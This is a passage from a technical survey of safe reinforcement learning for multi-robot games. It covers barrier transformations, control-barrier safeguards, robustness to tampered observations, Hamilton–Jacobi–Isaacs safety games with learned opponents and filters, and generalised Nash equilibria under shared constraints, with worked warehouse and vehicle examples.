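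Mahmud and colleagues prove that the original and transformed trajectories stay linked in this way, which they say earlier papers on the transformation had not examined. Any finite bound on s therefore keeps the shelf off the walls, even though the robots' policies may still be far from the equilibrium. For example, if s is only proved to stay between −5 and 5, the shelf always stays between −0.99 m and 1.96 m. This state-wise constraint holds with certainty from the start of learning, which makes it much stronger than the average constraint of a CMDP.

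The difficulty is in step 2, because changing coordinates does not by itself keep s finite. Mahmud and colleagues give the example ẋ = x + x²u with limits of ±0.5 on x and the policy u = −x, which gives ẋ = x − x³. Starting from 0.1, x passes 0.5 after about 1.75 seconds and continues towards 1. In the new coordinates, s goes to infinity as x reaches 0.5. The policy has to keep s finite, and a learned policy keeps changing.

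Proofs of step 2 usually rely on a *Lyapunov function*, a single number that shrinks as the system settles. Kamalapurkar and colleagues combine the players' values with the errors in their weights. With s in place of their x, the function is

$$V_L=\sum_i V_i(s)+\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(\tilde W_{ci}^{\top}\Gamma_i^{-1}\tilde W_{ci}+\tilde W_{ai}^{\top}\tilde W_{ai}\Big),$$

where W̃_ci and W̃_ai are the weight errors of player i's critic and actor, and Γ_i is a matrix from the least-squares update. If V_L decreases whenever the state or the errors are large, it can never rise much above its starting value.

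That does not always keep s finite. In the transformed shelf game, V_i is the integral of 2b(x) from the line to the shelf's position. It approaches 2.43 at the left wall and 6.59 at the right wall, because bringing the shelf back from a wall incurs only a finite total penalty. The two robots' values add up to 4.87 at the left wall, and the argument rules out contact only if V_L stays below 4.87. A shelf that starts at x = 1 contributes 2.77, which leaves 2.09 for the errors in the initial weights. Accordingly, Mahmud and colleagues claim only local stability for their method, and Kamalapurkar and colleagues choose their learning gains from an upper bound on the initial errors. A designer who does not know the right weights has to guess that bound.

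### When the premises fail

If the shelf starts at or beyond a wall, s is undefined, and so is the policy. The control barrier condition in an earlier section drives a robot back out of the walkway, but the transformation cannot bring the shelf back between the walls. Measurement errors can also make s undefined. If the shelf is at 1.99 m and the sensor reads 1 cm too high, the measured position is exactly at the wall.

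The method also depends on the model. Kamalapurkar and colleagues assume that the players know f and every g_j exactly. Mahmud and colleagues allow unknown constants in the model, such as friction coefficients, and estimate them from data. Until the data identify the constants, their theorem requires a fallback controller that keeps s bounded without using their values. In their two simulations, the data identified the constants within about a hundred-thousandth of a time unit, so they did not use a separate controller. Estimating the constants can't correct for an effect that the model omits. The controller in *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control* (Mahmud, Abudia and colleagues, 2021) measures only positions and estimates the velocities, but it again needs known dynamics.

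Learning needs *sufficient excitation*, meaning data varied enough to determine all the weights. Kamalapurkar and colleagues' theorem requires the preselected states to supply this variety at every future time. Whether they do depends on actor weights that the players haven't reached yet, so a designer cannot check the condition in advance. In *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, Cohen and Belta (2023) give as their main objection to barrier-transformation methods, including that of Yang and colleagues, that safety depends on the learning algorithm converging, and convergence depends on excitation that nobody can verify in practice.

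A network approximates the value functions well only on a bounded set of states, so one must prove that the system stays in that set. But this proof relies on the network being accurate there, which makes it circular. Kamalapurkar and colleagues avoid this by calculating a set from the initial errors, then adding neurons if the set turns out to be too small. Their theorem assumes that every g_j is bounded, but the barrier introduces a factor B(s) that grows exponentially as the shelf nears a wall. The theorem therefore does not apply unchanged to the transformed game, and Mahmud and colleagues use bounds that hold only on bounded sets.

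The argument also holds only if the players can push as hard as the policy requires. In the earlier example, the robot's position and speed were within their limits, but it was too close to the walkway to stop in time. Its transformed state would be finite, yet no policy could keep it finite. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, call this the feasibility issue and note that current safe multi-agent methods often do not address it. The transformation treats every state in the box as permissible, although only those in the invariant set are safe.

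With unlimited effort, the first robot could protect the shelf even from an uncooperative partner. If the second robot pushes steadily towards the right wall at 10 m/s, the first robot's policy u = −s stops the shelf where s = 10, about 0.3 mm from the wall. If the first robot's motors can reach only 3 m/s, the shelf hits the wall.

Finally, the proofs assume continuous time, so infrequent updates can cause overshoot, as they did with the barrier filters. If the shelf is at 1.99 m and the robots update their inputs every 0.3 seconds, they drive it through the opposite wall before the next update.

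### Limits that are not boxes

The transformation acts on each state variable separately, so it can express only an upper and a lower limit on each one. In two dimensions the permitted set is a rectangle, and in more dimensions it is a hyperrectangle. Cohen and Belta point out that this excludes most collision avoidance. If a pillar stands in the middle of a room, every rectangle that leaves out the pillar lies entirely to one side of it, so a robot confined to that rectangle could never drive round. A minimum distance between two robots isn't a box either, because where each robot may go depends on where the other is. (A later section asks what counts as a solution in that case.)

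One alternative keeps the original coordinates and adds to each player's objective a term that grows near a forbidden region. *Safe Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Multiplayer Systems* (2024) does this for static and moving regions, and gets its excitation from extrapolated states instead of probing noise. *Optimal safe control of spacecraft attitude* (2025) uses a non-zero-sum game to coordinate the repulsion from several forbidden orientations.

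If the extra term stays finite at the edge, a player may still do better overall by crossing it, as with the fixed penalties in an earlier section. Mahmud and colleagues object that if the term goes to infinity, the safety proof has to assume a smooth value function. That assumption is doubtful behind a pillar. Where the routes to the left and right are equally good, the value function has a crease, and the gradient that the actor uses to calculate its input jumps from one side to the other.

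*Barrier states* avoid the restriction to boxes in another way. Almubarak, Theodorou and Sadegh (2021), in *Barrier States Embedded Iterative Dynamic Game for Robust and Safe Trajectory Optimization*, keep the original state variables and add a new one, for example

$$w=\frac{1}{h(x)}-\frac{1}{h(0)},$$

where h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the right-hand wall, h(x) = 2 − x, so w is 0 on the line and 9.5 at 1.9 m. The system is safe exactly as long as w stays finite. Since h can be any smooth function of the state, it can describe a round pillar as easily as a wall.

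One application is *min–max trajectory optimisation*, which plans a motion against an imagined opponent that represents wind or errors in the model. The opponent can also drive w towards infinity, so the calculation may not converge unless the opponent's effort is penalised fairly heavily. The penalty weakens the opponent, so the plan is robust only to disturbances of that reduced strength. In simulations of a pendulum and of a quadrotor in wind, the method completed the tasks safely and with much less variation than a version without an opponent, but it deviated more from the target.

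### A safeguard that does not wait for learning

Cohen and Belta deal with their own objection by separating safety from learning. They take any learned policy k(x, t) and add a correction that pushes the system away from the edge:

$$u=k(x,t)-c\,g(x)^{\top}\nabla\Phi(x),\qquad \Phi(x)=\Big(\frac{1}{h(x)}-\frac{1}{h(0)}\Big)^2.$$

The method allows barriers other than 1/h. For the right-hand wall with c = 0.01, the correction is 0.01 m/s at x = 1 and 19 m/s at x = 1.9, so it barely affects the policy until the shelf is near the wall. Close enough to the edge, the correction outweighs any bounded input from the learner. Φ then has to fall, so it cannot reach infinity and the system cannot reach the edge. This holds even if the learning never converges. The learner explores by simulating an estimated model at other states, while the real system always runs with the correction.

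The safeguard still needs inputs that act directly on h near the edge of the permitted states, and it assumes those inputs have no size limit. Cohen and Belta warn that a small c delays the correction until the system is very close to the edge, where the required input may exceed what the actuators can deliver. Their method is also designed for a single controller.

### When two limits pull in opposite directions

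*Reinforcement learning in pursuit-evasion differential game* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of safeguard to a game. A pursuer must catch an evader without hitting a moving obstacle or driving left faster than 20 m/s. The pursuer's input is the sum of a learned min–max policy, a correction for disturbances and a safeguard. Because the input sets acceleration, the safeguard uses a high-order barrier of the kind described earlier to avoid the obstacle.

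The two limits can conflict. Suppose the pursuer is already moving left at 20 m/s and a faster obstacle catches up from directly behind. To avoid it, the pursuer would have to accelerate left, which the speed limit forbids. If the obstacle is slightly to one side, the pursuer can swerve.

Each of the two limits has a direction in which the pursuer's input affects it most. The theorem requires that these directions not lie along the same line when the pursuer is at both limits. An angle of 1° between them is enough because the theorem puts no cap on the input, but the pursuer might then need an enormous sideways acceleration.

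The proof also requires the gains for the two limits to be balanced. With the gains listed for the simulation, 1,000 for the obstacle and 10 for speed, the proof's inequality holds only if the two directions are within about 1° of a right angle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues include a bound on the obstacle's speed in their formula, although they say the safeguard does not need one.

In the simulation, the safeguarded pursuer avoided the obstacle and caught the evader after 23.5 seconds. Without the safeguard, the pursuer hit the obstacle twice and broke the speed limit. This is evidence that the safeguard can prevent collisions, but not that it can resolve conflicts between constraints. At the two sharp turns the paper describes, the safeguarded pursuer was moving left at 8 m/s in one and right in the other, so it was not close to the speed limit.

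### Fixed-time learning and the state of the evidence

*Safe fixed-time reinforcement learning for nonlinear zero-sum games with obstacle avoidance awareness* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Automatica*) adds a time limit by proving convergence in *fixed time*, meaning that the limit does not depend on the starting state. For example, a system that follows ẋ = −x³ − x^(1/3) reaches zero within 1.67 seconds from any positive start, whereas a system that follows ẋ = −x takes longer to get within a given distance of zero the further away it starts.

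One method treats the disturbance as an opponent in a zero-sum game and adds a barrier term for the obstacles to the objective, with a constant that balances safety against optimality. It includes a sufficient condition for a Nash equilibrium that is both safe and reached in fixed time, and a learning rule that needs only a critic. But fixed-time convergence can require a lot of effort. In the example, the x³ term requires a speed of 1,000 at x = 10.

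These methods have been tested only in a few simulations. Yang and colleagues present one example; Wang, Yu and colleagues present two scenarios; and *Safe Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Multiplayer Systems* presents three. These simulations show that a controller can work on a system whose equations the designer wrote down, but not how often it would fail on a real robot with delays, sensor noise and weak motors.

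Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2023), in *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, study larger problems, using simulated vehicles and drones with up to 12 state variables between the two players. A player's value is infinite if the equilibrium trajectory violates that player's constraint, so the value function jumps at the boundary of the states from which this happens. They do not use a transformation to smooth out this jump.

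A network trained only to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at random states can miss such a jump. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which the true function is −1 to the left of zero and 0 to the right. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a network that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies the equation at practically every sampled point. They therefore also train the network on equilibrium trajectories that they compute separately, including some with collisions or near-collisions. This hybrid method generalised better and produced safer control than two alternatives, one that sharpened the constraint gradually and one that made the value continuous by adding a state variable.

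They also found that the resulting control can be unsafe even when the error in the value function is small. The players' inputs depend on the gradient of the value, which can be wrong even where the value is nearly right. For the same reason, a critic's low average error would be poor evidence that its player is safe. The players learn offline from known dynamics, so these larger experiments do not test safety during learning on a running system.

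## What if an opponent tries to force a violation?

Most players in the previous section had their own goals and gained nothing from another player's violation, but an opponent may want to cause one. It can falsify what the robot senses or push on the robot directly. The same analysis covers wind, worn brakes and model errors, because a controller that can handle the worst push of a given size can handle any other push of that size.

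### False readings

A trained policy chooses its actions from observations, so a false reading can lead to a bad action even when the robot and the floor are unchanged. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, measured this effect. They trained simulated robots with the PID Lagrangian method described earlier, froze the policies, and then changed every observation by at most a small fixed amount. In the running task, the robots had to run fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the circling task, they earned reward for following a circle wider than the region they had to stay in.

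| Task | Cost, no tampering | Highest cost, tampering | Highest cost, tampering, after robust training | Return lost to robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, running | 0 | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 89 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 29 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 4.5 | 81 | 5.7 | 34% |

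The figures are averages over five training runs with 50 test episodes each. Robust training here means training the policy on tampered observations. The last column compares returns without tampering.

Tampering raised the car's return in the running task from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. In the two-route example, if false readings made the robot take the walkway half the time instead of a quarter, its return would rise from 7 to 8 and its cost from 5 to 10. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when the budget limits an agent's return, every policy with a higher return than the best feasible one is over budget. They also show that if the agent may mix policies, the best feasible policy uses its whole budget, so it has no margin for error.

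Training with random sensor noise did not help the car in the running task. Its cost under targeted tampering was still 184. A defence designed for ordinary reinforcement learning did not work reliably either. Tampering that only disrupts a robot's actions often lowers its return and keeps it away from dangerous states, so a policy can resist this tampering and still be easy to push over its cost budget.

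In theory, a policy that stays within budget under the most costly tampering of a given size stays within budget under any tampering of that size. However, the training only approximates the most costly tampering. For the four-legged runner, a search for tampering that maximises cost produced a cost of 66, while a search for tampering that maximises reward produced a cost of 121. The first search had missed the worst case, so the low costs in the table are evidence of robustness to the available attacks, not a guarantee.

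Liu and colleagues also bound the cost that a single false reading can add. If c_max is the largest cost of one step and p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, the added cost is at most

$$2L\epsilon\,\Big(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,c_{\max},$$

where ε is the size of the error and L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input. With γ = 0.99, Lε = 0.01 and c_max = 1, the bound is about 2. A policy that reacts less sharply to small changes in its input has a lower bound, whatever the opponent does.

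### When only some of a team's readings are false

In a team, robots with correct readings might compensate for those with false ones. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested this with four safe multi-agent algorithms and three kinds of simulated task: a robotic hand, a running robot with several controllers, and cars at an intersection. The attack gave false readings to only some of the agents and took into account how the rest were likely to respond.

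In the hand task, which has six agents, a multi-agent Lagrangian method had a cost of 0 and a return of 619 without tampering. With false readings for three agents, its cost rose to 21 and its return to 627. The cost of a multi-agent version of CPO rose from 66 to 130. Random errors raised its cost almost as much, to 129, but also lowered its return.

Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the cost added in one step. The bound grows with the square of the number of affected agents, but only linearly with the size of the errors. The measured costs grew more slowly with the number of agents. For the Lagrangian method, they were 8, 11 and 21 with one, two and three agents affected, whereas quadratic growth would have multiplied the cost by nine from one agent to three. Larger errors did not always do more damage.

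Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules may make a team easier to attack, because the rules make its members more predictable. The main experiments don't test this, since they cover only constrained algorithms. They also assume an attacker with full access to the agents' policies and value networks, which a real attacker might not have. As possible defences, Zhu and colleagues propose robust training and a monitor that compares predicted cost with observed cost, since monitoring reward alone would miss these attacks. They did not test either defence.

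### The safety game

The theory is more complete for an opponent that acts on the robot's motion but not its sensors. Let the next state be x′ = f(x, u, d), where the controller chooses u and the opponent chooses the *disturbance* d from a bounded set. A margin g(x) gives the distance to a violation and is negative once the robot has violated the constraint.

In the *safety game*, the score is the smallest margin that the robot ever reaches. The controller tries to make this score as large as possible and the opponent tries to make it as small as possible. As with a state-wise constraint, good behaviour at other times can't offset a violation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the value of the game as

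$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the discrete form of the *Isaacs equation*. The smallest margin from now on is either the current margin or the smallest future margin. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can satisfy the constraint forever from x, whatever the opponent does. These states form the largest set from which any controller can guarantee safety.

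The order of max and min lets the opponent see the controller's action before responding. Suppose the robot must dodge left or right, and the opponent hits it by choosing the same side. The opponent always hits if it moves second, but if it had to move first, the robot could always dodge to the other side. The equation therefore assumes a stronger opponent than most robots will meet.

A vehicle driving towards a walkway at 10 m/s with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If an opponent can remove up to 1 m/s² of braking, the vehicle may need 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m. From 11 m away, it can stop 1 m short of the walkway without the opponent, but the opponent can make it overshoot by 1.5 m. The value of that state is 1 without the opponent and −1.5 with it.

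At distance p and speed v, the value with the opponent is V = p − v²/8. One can check this against the continuous-time version, the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*:

$$0=\min\Big\{g(x)-V(x),\;\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\nabla V(x)^{\top}f(x,u,d)\Big\},$$

where f is now the rate at which the state changes. The margin is g = p, so g − V = v²/8, which is never negative. With the hardest braking and the most interference, the other term is −v + (v/4)(5 − 1) = 0. The smaller of the two is zero, as the equation requires.

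Few systems have a formula like this, and the standard numerical method computes V on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, the vehicle's distance and speed give 10,000 grid points. A simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables would need 10⁷². (The MPPI method in an earlier section that computed its invariant set in advance had to use a simplified car model for the same reason.)

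### A version that a network can learn

Reinforcement learning can approximate V from simulated experience, but the Isaacs equation must first be modified because it can have many solutions. Suppose the robot is parked 3 m from the walkway and nobody can move it. Its state never changes, so the equation becomes V = min{3, V}. The correct answer, 3, satisfies this, but so do 1 and −5.

The remedy is to mix in a little of the present margin. In Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, the equation for the value of a state together with both players' actions is

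$$Q(x,u,d)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u'}\,\min_{d'}\,Q(x',u',d')\Big\}.$$

For the parked robot, the only solution is now 3. Li and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and motion without randomness. Li and colleagues credit the use of reinforcement learning for such safety values to a 2019 paper by Fisac and co-authors.

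The discount makes the values too optimistic. Suppose the controller can't avoid a path with margins of 4, 3, 2 and then −1 forever. The true value of every state is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are 0.10, −0.33, −0.70 and −1, so the first state looks safe although a violation is certain. With γ = 0.99, the first state's value is −0.88. The error is always optimistic because the present margin is never lower than the true value. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted values approach the true ones as γ approaches 1, and assume from then on that γ is close enough.

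### Training a controller against a learned opponent

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train a controller and its opponent together, for robots with too many state variables for a grid. As Hsu and colleagues outline it, training repeats three steps:

1. Simulate games between the controller and the disturbance, and store what happened.
2. Use these data to update a critic, a network that estimates the safety value, along with both players. The controller learns actions that raise the estimate, and the disturbance learns actions that lower it.
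3. Play saved versions of the controller and the disturbance against each other and rank them. A controller that has learned to beat only its latest opponent will rank low.

The result is a fallback controller optimized only for safety, and a learned opponent. Hsu and colleagues do not trust the fallback controller by itself, so a safety filter checks each action the task policy proposes before the robot carries it out. The filter simulates the action followed by the fallback controller's response, computes a region around the simulated path that should contain every path the disturbance could cause, and checks that region for collisions. They evaluated the method on an autonomous car.

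*Gameplay filters*, which Nguyen, Hsu and co-authors introduced in 2024, replace this region with a simulated match. The filter simulates the proposed action, then has the fallback controller play against the learned opponent, and rejects the action if the simulated robot violates the constraint. As Oh and colleagues note, this requires only a simulator that runs faster than real time, not the equations of motion.

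Suppose the vehicle is 13 m from the walkway at 10 m/s, and its planner proposes keeping that speed for another 0.1 seconds. It would then be 12 m away and need 12.5 m to stop, so a simulated match against the strongest opponent ends in a violation and the filter rejects the action. But if the learned opponent removes only 0.5 m/s² of braking, the simulated vehicle stops in 11.1 m, and the filter allows an action that a stronger opponent could turn into a violation.

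Training can also settle on a weak opponent. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method converges, but only locally. If the players start close enough to an equilibrium, they approach it, and neither can then improve by making a small change to its policy. A very different disturbance might still defeat the controller.

### A filter that intervenes early

A last-moment filter uses the task policy's actions until the next state might have a negative value, then switches to the fallback controller. If the learned value is slightly too high, the filter switches too late.

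Oh and colleagues prove that the exact value function V is itself a valid control barrier function in discrete time, and that the set it certifies is the largest defensible one. Their filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\min_{d}\,Q(x,u,d)\;\ge\;\beta\big(V(x)\big),$$

where Q is the safety value of taking action u against disturbance d, without the discount, and β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, a vehicle with a value of 1.5 m may lose at most 15 cm of it in the next step, and one with a value of 0.1 m may lose at most 1 cm. The filter therefore makes small corrections early. It needs no equations of motion while the robot runs, because Q already takes the next state into account. To avoid searching for the worst disturbance every time, Oh and colleagues train another network to predict it for any state and action.

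Researchers tested the new filter on a simulated four-legged robot. The opponent could push anywhere on the robot's torso, in any direction, with a force of up to 50 N, and a trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials. A last-moment filter raised this to 38%, but kept switching between the two controllers and often prevented the robot from moving forward. With the new filter, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials and walked steadily.

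Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, the opponent in the trials was the same network that the new filter uses to predict the worst disturbance. The new filter therefore had the opponent's exact policy built into its constraint, while the last-moment filter faced an opponent it hadn't trained with. A fairer test would use opponents trained afterwards, specifically to defeat each filter.

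Oh and colleagues ran such a test on a pendulum that had to stay within 60° of upright. They calculated the worst disturbance separately for each of three filters and started 20 trials near the edge of each filter's certified set. All the trials were safe. The learned filter's advantage was its larger set, which was much larger than those of two hand-designed barriers and nearly as large as the largest defensible set. For a system with two state variables, a grid calculation can find that largest set.

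### What a learned value does not certify

The theorem about V applies to the exact solution of the Isaacs equation. A network only approximates that solution, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's guarantees don't carry over directly. If the network gives a value of +0.2 to a state whose true value is −0.3, the filter will let the robot enter a state from which the opponent can force a violation.

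The network that predicts disturbances adds two more approximations. It may miss the worst disturbance, and it measures harm by the learned value, which may be wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that if the predicted disturbance is at least as harmful as those predicted by all networks with similar parameters, an action that passes the check against it also passes against the others. The proof doesn't cover quite different disturbances or show that passing the check keeps the robot safe.

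A designer can also obtain a certificate after training by testing the learned value on many simulated starts and raising the threshold for safety until the remaining failures are rare enough. This gives a statistical guarantee for similar starts. Alternatively, the robot can simulate ahead before each action, as *ISAACS* and gameplay filters do. Both approaches depend on the simulator and on the assumed limits on the disturbance, so a guarantee against pushes of up to 50 N does not cover a 60 N push.

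It doesn't cover false sensor readings either, because the safety game assumes that the controller knows the true state. If the vehicle is 12 m from the walkway at 10 m/s and its sensor reads 13 m, a perfect value function gives a margin of 0.5 m when the true margin is −0.5 m. The designer could subtract the largest possible sensor error from every margin, but only if that error has a known limit.

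### Opponents that attack the task

An opponent can also do harm without causing a violation. If it keeps pushing the warehouse robot backwards on open floor, the robot stays safe but never reaches its charging dock. Training only against attacks on safety gives a controller no incentive to prepare for this, while training only against attacks on its return may not teach it to protect the constraint.

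Li and colleagues therefore train against both kinds of opponent. Their method, *dual policy iteration*, maintains a safety policy and a task policy and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the safety policy's value at each state against the opponent that does most harm to safety.
2. Improve the safety policy by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest such value.
3. Find the states that the safety policy can defend. In these states, improve the task policy against the opponent that does most harm to its return, using only actions that keep the safety value at zero or more.
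4. In all other states, copy the safety policy, since the opponent can force a violation there anyway and the best the robot can do is limit it.

When the vehicle with 5 m/s² brakes is travelling at 10 m/s, step 3 applies if it is at least 12.5 m from the walkway. If it is closer, step 4 applies and it brakes as hard as it can.

The set of defended states never shrinks from one round to the next, and Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the best possible ones. The task policy may have to be random, because if two safe routes are equally good and the opponent can block only one, it can block a robot that always takes the same route every time. The safety policy never needs to be random, because the opponent responds after seeing its action.

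This proof also applies only when there are finitely many states and actions. The practical version uses separate networks for the two policies, the two opponents and their values, plus one that outputs a Lagrange multiplier for each state. The multiplier penalises unsafe actions but does not rule them out, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

Li and colleagues compared this version with five other algorithms on a cart balancing a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five training runs each. A Lagrangian method and a method that used safety values but no opponent both stayed safe without interference, but not under attack. Only the new method and a simpler variant, trained against the safety opponent alone, stayed safe in every test. The variant stayed safe even under attacks meant to lower its return, which it had not faced in training. This is expected, because a controller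 that can keep the system within a set of states despite every possible disturbance can do so whatever the opponent is trying to achieve. The full method earned considerably more return than the variant.

It also earned a higher return than the Lagrangian method without interference, so robustness did not reduce return in these tasks. But Liu and colleagues found that robust training against false readings reduced return by between 11% and 49%. The two results come from different tasks and algorithms, and Li and colleagues limited the opponents to between a quarter and half of the controller's own range on the cart and the car. All the opponents in their tests also came from the new method's own training, which again gave it an advantage over algorithms that had not trained against them.

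### Is worst-case play too cautious?

Most people and robots that share a floor are not trying to cause an accident. Zhang and colleagues object that treating everyone as an opponent can make a robot much too cautious. With 10 m of clear floor, the vehicle could drive at 10 m/s if nobody interfered with its brakes, but only at 8.9 m/s if someone might. The loss is modest here but far greater when the disturbance is another driver.

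Suppose two vehicles drive toward each other in a corridor at 10 m/s each, with a sideways gap of 1.5 m between them and a wall on the other side of each. If each can move sideways at 3 m/s, the oncoming vehicle can cross the gap in half a second, while the two get 10 m closer. If it swerves when they are 11 m apart, it will be directly in front of the other vehicle just before they meet. Braking only delays the crash, and the oncoming vehicle can match any attempt to swerve past it. The safety game therefore gives every ordinary pass a negative value, and a robot that avoided negative values would never enter the corridor.

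The alternative is to model the other driver as a player with its own objective, who would also lose from a crash. This makes the game general-sum. Zhang and colleagues trained the value networks described in the previous section for games of this kind. In one of their tests, two drivers approach an intersection without traffic lights and choose their accelerations for three seconds. Each prefers gentle acceleration and a final speed near 18 m/s. An "aggressive" driver considers only the area where the cars could actually collide, while a cautious one adds a margin around it.

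The table gives the average error in the learned value and the share of starts that led to a collision. It counts only starts from which the separately computed equilibrium avoids a collision.

| Training method | Aggressive and cautious: error | Collisions | Both cautious: error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation alone | 15.3 | 83.3% | 114.7 | 83.5% |
| Equation and equilibrium paths | 9.4 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 1.3% |
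| Gradually sharpened constraint | 79.4 | 0.5% | 21.8 | 8.5% |
| Extra state variable | 123.8 | 42.7% | 130.5 | 16.5% |

When an aggressive driver met a cautious one, the network trained on the equation alone collided in 83% of starts, compared with 0.5% for the network trained with a gradually sharpened constraint. The first network had only a fifth of the second's average error, so a designer who chose between them on that measure would have picked the far more dangerous one.

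These results show that cars can cross without assuming hostility, but the protection is weaker. Even with equilibrium paths in the training data, up to 3.5% of avoidable collisions still happened in these two pairings when both cars followed the learned policies. An equilibrium also protects a driver only if the other driver follows the same equilibrium. The two robots at the doorway in the first section failed to do this.

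Drivers also don't know each other's objectives in advance. Zhang and colleagues let each player update its beliefs about the other based on that player's past actions. They note, however, that nobody has proved that values exist for general-sum games with such hidden information and state constraints.

A compromise is to keep the safety game but allow the opponent only plausible actions. If oncoming vehicles never swerve by more than 1 m, the ordinary pass in the corridor is safe again. The robot could start with a wide range of actions and narrow it as it learns how others behave. But an opponent could take advantage of this by behaving well at first. If the vehicle lowers its allowance for lost braking from 1 to 0.5 m/s² after an uneventful hour, it will accept a stopping distance of 11.1 m, and an opponent that has been holding back can then force a violation.

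In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) deal with this by making the robot's learning algorithm part of the game. The state then includes the robot's current beliefs, so the safety analysis can account for how the other player's behaviour changes those beliefs. This adds many state variables, and they again use adversarial reinforcement learning to approximate the solution. They demonstrate the method with Bayesian updates of explicit beliefs and with large pre-trained networks that predict where others will move.

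## What counts as a solution when the players' constraints depend on each other?

Suppose two warehouse robots share a charging station that can supply at most 1 kilowatt. If robot 1 draws x₁ kilowatts and robot 2 draws x₂, they must keep x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the amount each may draw depends on how much the other draws. The first section's definition of Nash equilibrium, which assumes that each player chooses from a fixed set of policies, does not cover this case.

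### Equilibria under a shared limit

A *generalised Nash equilibrium* replaces the fixed set with one that depends on the other players. Let X_i(x₋ᵢ) be the choices open to player i when the others choose x₋ᵢ. The choices x\* form a generalised Nash equilibrium if every player's choice is permitted and, for every player i,

$$J_i(x_i^*,x_{-i}^*)\;\ge\; J_i(x_i,x_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for all } x_i\in X_i(x_{-i}^*).$$

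Suppose each robot maximizes the power it draws, so J_i = x_i. If robot 1 draws 0.3 kW and robot 2 draws 0.7 kW, neither can draw more without overloading the station, so this is an equilibrium. Every other split that uses the full kilowatt is also an equilibrium, including the one in which robot 1 gets nothing.

With so many equilibria, the robots can run into the same problem as at the doorway in the first section. If robot 1 follows the split (0.7, 0.3) and robot 2 follows (0.4, 0.6), they draw 1.3 kW together. Learning by trial and error can fail in the same way. If they are drawing 0.5 and 0.3 kW and both take the 0.2 kW that is free, the total is 1.2 kW. If they take turns, whichever robot goes first gets all the spare power. The robots therefore need a rule that picks one equilibrium, or a procedure that leads them to the same one.

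### One price for everyone

A common rule is to require that all players have the same Lagrange multiplier for the shared constraint. At an equilibrium, player i's multiplier λ_i is the rate at which its return would rise if it alone could draw slightly more power. A generalised Nash equilibrium that meets this requirement is called a *variational equilibrium*.

When J_i = x_i, this rule does not narrow the choice of split. An extra kilowatt is worth 1 to each robot at every split, so every split that uses the full kilowatt is a variational equilibrium.

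The rule does single out one split when each robot gains less from extra power the more it already has. If J₁ = 2 ln x₁ and J₂ = ln x₂, then λ₁ = 2/x₁ and λ₂ = 1/x₂. At an equal split the multipliers are 4 and 2, so robot 1 would gain more from extra power than robot 2. The multipliers are equal only when robot 1 draws 2/3 kW and robot 2 draws 1/3 kW, where both are 3.

But which equilibrium is the variational one depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer of robot 1 multiplies its reward by 10, the robot's preferences and the set of generalised Nash equilibria stay the same, but the variational equilibrium now gives the robot 20/21 of the power. Using the same multiplier for every robot makes sense in a fleet whose owner measures all rewards in the same units. If the robots came from competing companies, each designer would have a reason to inflate its own robot's rewards.

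### Constrained Markov games

The same idea extends to decisions made over time. In a *constrained Markov game*, the players observe a state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their joint action determines the next state, each player's reward and one or more costs. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) limits the expected total of each cost, as a CMDP does. Given the other players' policies, a player may use only policies that keep every expected cost within its budget. A *Nash policy* is a feasible set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching to another permitted policy.

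A game in which players' constraints depend on each other does not always have an equilibrium. For constraints on averages, a standard sufficient condition is that each player can meet its constraint with room to spare whatever policies the others use. Every player then always has a best permitted response, and the set of policies it may use doesn't change abruptly when another player's policy changes slightly. The usual existence proof needs both properties.

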